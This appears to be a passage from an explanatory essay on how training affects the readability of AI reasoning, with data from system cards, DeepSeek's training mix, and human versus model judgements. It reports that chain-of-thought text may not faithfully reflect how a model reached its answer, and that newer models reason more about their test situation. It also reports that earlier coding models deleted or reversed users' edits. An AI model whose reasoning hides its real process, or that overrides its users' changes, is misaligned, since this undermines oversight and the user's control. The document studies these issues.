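Readable reasoning also may not explain how a model reached its answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist William Merrill said that nothing guarantees a chain of thought is meaningful. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubted in the same article that reinforcement learning encourages models to give a faithful account of how they reached an answer. Training on human text may make the reasoning easier to read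 without making it more faithful.

### Unusual words in OpenAI's models

The strongest evidence of strange wording in widely used models comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". These resemble the repeated words of the negotiating agents of 2017. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a forum essay about reasoning text, cites measurements in which the word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times more often in o3's reasoning than in web text.

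According to a researcher who worked on those measurements, reinforcement learning for general ability gave words new meanings, while the extreme repetition came mostly from later safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning itself. If this is right, training a model directly on examples of reasoning doesn't always make its reasoning more readable, so the quality and purpose of the examples matter.

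Nostalgebraist argues in the same discussion that o3's strange wording is an exception, an accident of one company's training. Models from Google, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and several other developers write reasoning much closer to ordinary English, and some are more capable than o3. The researcher replies that other developers may have trained their models' reasoning to be readable, as DeepSeek did with R1. Commenters also discuss a report that Anthropic directly supervised its models' reasoning until recently, and that it trained later models on examples from those earlier ones.

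Settling this disagreement would require comparing two long training runs from the same starting model, one with pressure toward readable reasoning and one without. Reading the reasoning of more finished models can't settle it, because developers rarely disclose what they did to that reasoning. DeepSeek ran a small version of the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model, and the language drifted without the pressure. But the test measured only which language the words belonged to, not whether they kept their meanings.

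Measurements in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, avoid some of the trouble with graders. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. Apollo counted the share of reasoning tokens written in non-Latin scripts:

| Model | Non-Latin tokens in reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% |
| A version of GPT-5.2 | 0.012% |
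| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% |

Roughly one token in 180 from GPT-5.3-Codex is foreign, about 34 times the rate for GPT-5. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and that they were more common when the model was stuck in repetitive loops. The count is easy to repeat, but it would miss an English word like "overshadow" used in a private sense. It also can't show whether the change came from reinforcement learning, different pretraining text or something else.

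Reinforcement learning can also change what a model reasons about, which a legibility score would not detect. OpenAI reports that o3 and newer models reasoned more about the test or training situation itself as they were trained for general ability.

### What developers disclose about their data

DeepSeek gives unusually detailed figures for the third stage of R1's training. The last column below comes from multiplying the number of examples of each kind by their average length:

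| Kind of example | Number | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 36% |
| Science and logic | 20,519 | 3% | 2% |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 6% |

General tasks make up more than a fifth of the examples but only about a seventeenth of the text, because worked solutions in mathematics and code are long. A developer who mixes in human data by counting examples may include much less human text than intended.

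These figures don't give the share of human writing, and one percentage couldn't describe it well because human and machine contributions are mixed within a single example. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, supplied some of the reasoning in the general examples, and people checked it. The mathematics and code examples pair existing problems with solutions that a model wrote.

OpenAI discloses less. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists real software work, such as code review and building web interfaces, among the model's training tasks but gives no proportions. The card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes one difficulty that OpenAI generated for training. Earlier coding models had sometimes deleted or reversed changes that a user made while the model was working. OpenAI therefore had another model play the user during reinforcement learning and make conflicting edits, and rewarded GPT-5.3-Codex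 for leaving those edits alone.

This partly resembles a generated curriculum, because one model creates a difficulty aimed at another's known weakness. But OpenAI chose the weakness from observed behaviour, and it doesn't describe a reward for making the edits as hard as possible or say how much of the training included them.

Microsoft gives more explicit proportions for phi-4's pretraining data but doesn't mention alternating blocks. Chen and colleagues warn that outsiders can learn about self-improvement inside the leading companies only from what those companies publish. A company might already return to human text at intervals, or have tried it and given up, without outsiders knowing.

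### Where human data still matters

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who teaches the course behind RLHF Book, sees different roles for human data at different stages. People's judgements about which of two responses is better still matter at the leading companies, which treat them as a competitive advantage, but academic studies often find that a model's judgements work about as well. A human judgement costs from $1 to more than $10, while a model's costs less than a cent.

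Lambert writes that human judgements vary a lot but have little consistent bias, while a model's judgements vary less but can share a systematic bias. As in the theory of model collapse, more data reduces the error from variation but not the bias. Some of the studies Lambert cites got their best results by sending the hard cases to people and most of the rest to a model. No study has worked out the right balance across all kinds of task.

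In Lambert's account, people select the data that first teaches a model a new ability, and synthetic data then scales it up. Human effort therefore comes at the beginning of each advance, whereas the proposal would return to human text regularly. The two approaches can be combined, since a developer could collect new human examples whenever users begin to want a new kind of help.

Lambert also argues that model collapse is an outdated worry, because it mainly affects a single model that trains on its own unfiltered output, and developers avoid it with filters, varied teacher models, the removal of duplicates and some real data. Self-play often lacks both the varied teachers and the real data. Since real data is one of these safeguards, the argument gives reason to think that collapse is preventable, but not that human text has become unnecessary.

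### Drift in conversation without training

Models can also drift within a single conversation, while their weights stay the same. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that when two copies of the model talked freely, they nearly always moved on to consciousness, and then often to expressions of gratitude and spiritual unity. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to fall into from many starting points. It was less common in test conversations that gave the model a specific task or role, but still appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of them.

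A slight preference is enough to cause this effect. Each message becomes part of the text that the other copy continues, so a theme that appears once becomes more likely to appear again. If each message has a 5% chance of introducing a theme, and the conversation never leaves it afterwards, 79% of conversations will reach that theme within 30 messages and 92% within 50.

A new conversation starts without the accumulated text, and a person who joins in can change the subject, but neither would undo a change in a model's weights. The foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's repetitive loops may partly come from the same kind of feedback, since a model also continues its own earlier reasoning. To separate the effect of this feedback from that of changed weights, a tester could compare the start of many fresh answers from versions saved before and after training. A change in the weights should show up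 there, before any loop begins.

If a developer trains on conversations that drift toward a favoured theme, the next model would learn to reach that theme sooner. A filter that removed only errors or bad grammar would not remove these conversations.
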